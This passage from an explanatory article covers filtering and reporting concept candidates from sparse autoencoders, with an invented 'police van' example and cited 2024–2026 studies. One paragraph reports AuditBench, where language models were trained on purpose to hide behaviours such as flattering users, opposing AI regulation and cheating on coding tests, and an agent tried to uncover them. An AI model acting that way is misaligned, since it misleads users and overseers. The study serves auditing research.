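Language-model tests should wait until the list is shorter because their cost grows with its length. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reports a cost of around $1 per concept for one such score. At that rate, scoring Castillo and colleagues' dictionary would cost $65,536. Repeated runs don't get easier with a shorter list, since retraining an SAE takes the same compute however many candidates are left. They still come last because they are unnecessary if the earlier tests leave nothing of interest, but anyone who already has several runs can use them right after merging.

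Existing pipelines follow parts of this order. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) first selects features whose directions have low average similarity to the others. GPT-4o-mini then labels each feature from its ten strongest sentences, or marks it as unlabelable if they share nothing clear. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) uses activation statistics to build a generous shortlist, then reviews the evidence for each feature more strictly. Generous early limits make sense because later tests can remove bad candidates that got through but can't restore good ones that were already discarded.

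The tests aren't fully independent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours partly predicts how much steering the feature needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. Filtering out redundant features may therefore also change how steerable the remaining set is.

### Ten invented candidates

In this invented example, a discovery method returns ten candidate concepts for the class "police van" from 500 photos. The filter merges vectors with a similarity above 0.85 and requires a coherence of 0.5, the thresholds ABC uses. Removing a random direction lowers the class score by 0.02, so removing a concept has to lower it by clearly more. The concept also needs a match in at least four of five reruns. A dash means the filter didn't need to run the test.

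| Candidate | Photos | Coherence | Drop in class score | Matches in reruns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed direction | 0 | – | – | – | Removed: never active |
| Front wheels | 310 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 5 | Kept as "wheels" |
| Rear wheels | 290 | – | – | – | Merged with front wheels: similarity of 0.91 |
| Police logo | 240 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 5 | Kept |
| Blue lights | 260 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 5 | Kept |
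| Assorted patches | 90 | 0.31 | – | – | Removed: incoherent |
| Wheels and logos | 120 | 0.54 | – | – | Split, then merged with "wheels" and "police logo" |
| Asphalt | 450 | 0.70 | 0.01 | – | Removed: no more effect than a random direction |
| Shiny paint | 150 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 1 | Removed: not reproducible |
| Watermark | 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 | Set aside for a person to check |

The filter might have dropped both wheel concepts if it had skipped the merging step. It would also have accepted the mixture of wheels and logos as coherent if it had not checked for separate groups.

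Before removing "shiny paint", the filter should check whether the reruns contain the same subspace divided differently. In this example they don't.

The drop in class score is an average over only the photos that contain the concept. Averaged over all 500, the watermark's drop of 0.35 would shrink to 0.002. The watermark fails the rerun test, but a rare concept that determines predictions is still worth reviewing by hand.

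### What filtering costs

Each extra filter removes some real concepts. If five filters each keep 95% of the real concepts and their errors are independent, 77% remain after all five. If each filter keeps only 70% of the rare ones, 17% of those remain. In practice, the filters tend to wrongly remove the same rare concepts, so more than 17% may remain, but rare concepts will still be lost disproportionately.

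The remaining concepts also explain less of the model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studies a language model that has to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. The full SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations at the last position of the sentence. The 15 features that the researchers had interpreted as carrying name information explained only 30.7%, whereas the 20 strongest features for each input explained 95%.

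This rules out presenting the 15 interpreted features as a description of the whole activation. They don't necessarily miss two thirds of what matters for the task, though, since an activation also carries information unrelated to names.

### Strict filtering or a ranked list

The main argument for strict filtering is that attention is limited. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. In one setup, the agent also had access to SAE features. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output too long and noisy for the agent, so they used a language model to score whether the features active at each position shared a theme, and discarded low-scoring positions.

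Even with this filter, the SAE tool helped little overall. It did help with one group of models that opposed AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But the researchers picked out this case, and several other tools did better on it, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, the model cheated on coding tests, and the features were directly relevant because they pointed to competitive programming problems. The agent still failed to work out the behaviour, so a good list of concepts isn't enough if the reader doesn't know how to use it.

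The case for a longer list is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They point out that the main negative results concern known concepts. For example, classifiers that used SAE features did no better on 113 classification tasks than classifiers that used the original activations. The positive results come from open questions, such as which properties of a headline predict how many readers it attracts.

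In that kind of research, an unreliable feature does limited harm. Once researchers get the idea from a feature that headlines about protests attract more readers, they can label the headlines directly and test the idea without the feature. A false lead wastes some of their time, but they can never test an idea that the filter removed. The test should use new headlines, however, because some features will match the original data by chance.

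Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, and that others think the distinction is too sharp because SAEs may become useful for both. Discovery also doesn't necessarily require SAEs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that simpler methods based on language models can compete at finding differences between models.

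A filter can also exclude unfamiliar concepts by treating them as noise. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses SAE features to analyse collections of text, has a language model discard labels about generic formatting, grammar or sentence structure. This is reasonable for finding topics, but it could hide a model's odd formatting habit. When Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero's chess concepts, they kept a concept if it didn't occur in games by top human players and if a second network could learn it and then choose the same moves as its teacher in new positions. Their filter tests whether a concept is useful without requiring people to recognise it.

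Strict filtering is therefore better for a short explanation or a fixed vocabulary like that of Castillo and colleagues. For an audit, it is safer to rank the candidates, show each one's test results, and remove only inactive candidates and exact duplicates. If the list is too long to check in full, people can check a random sample of the candidates near the bottom. If 1% of those candidates are valuable, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

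### What to report

Whoever publishes a filtered list should report how many candidates each stage removed and how much explained variance was lost. If $\hat{x}_{\text{all}}$ is the activation rebuilt from all candidates, $\hat{x}_{\text{kept}}$ the one rebuilt from those that remain, and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, the loss is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{kept}} \rVert^2 - \sum \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{all}} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

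For the 15 name features, the difference is 99.7% - 30.7% = 69 percentage points. A few massive activations can account for much of the variance, so the report should also include how much the predictions change when the model runs on the rebuilt activations.

Researchers should report how many candidates each test removes. Castillo and colleagues give a single figure for the frequency limits and the language-model review, so readers can't tell which removed most of the 49,275 features lost at that stage. Researchers should also list candidates that failed a test separately from those that were never tested. For instance, most of the features left out of the distilled core of 197 had never been scored.
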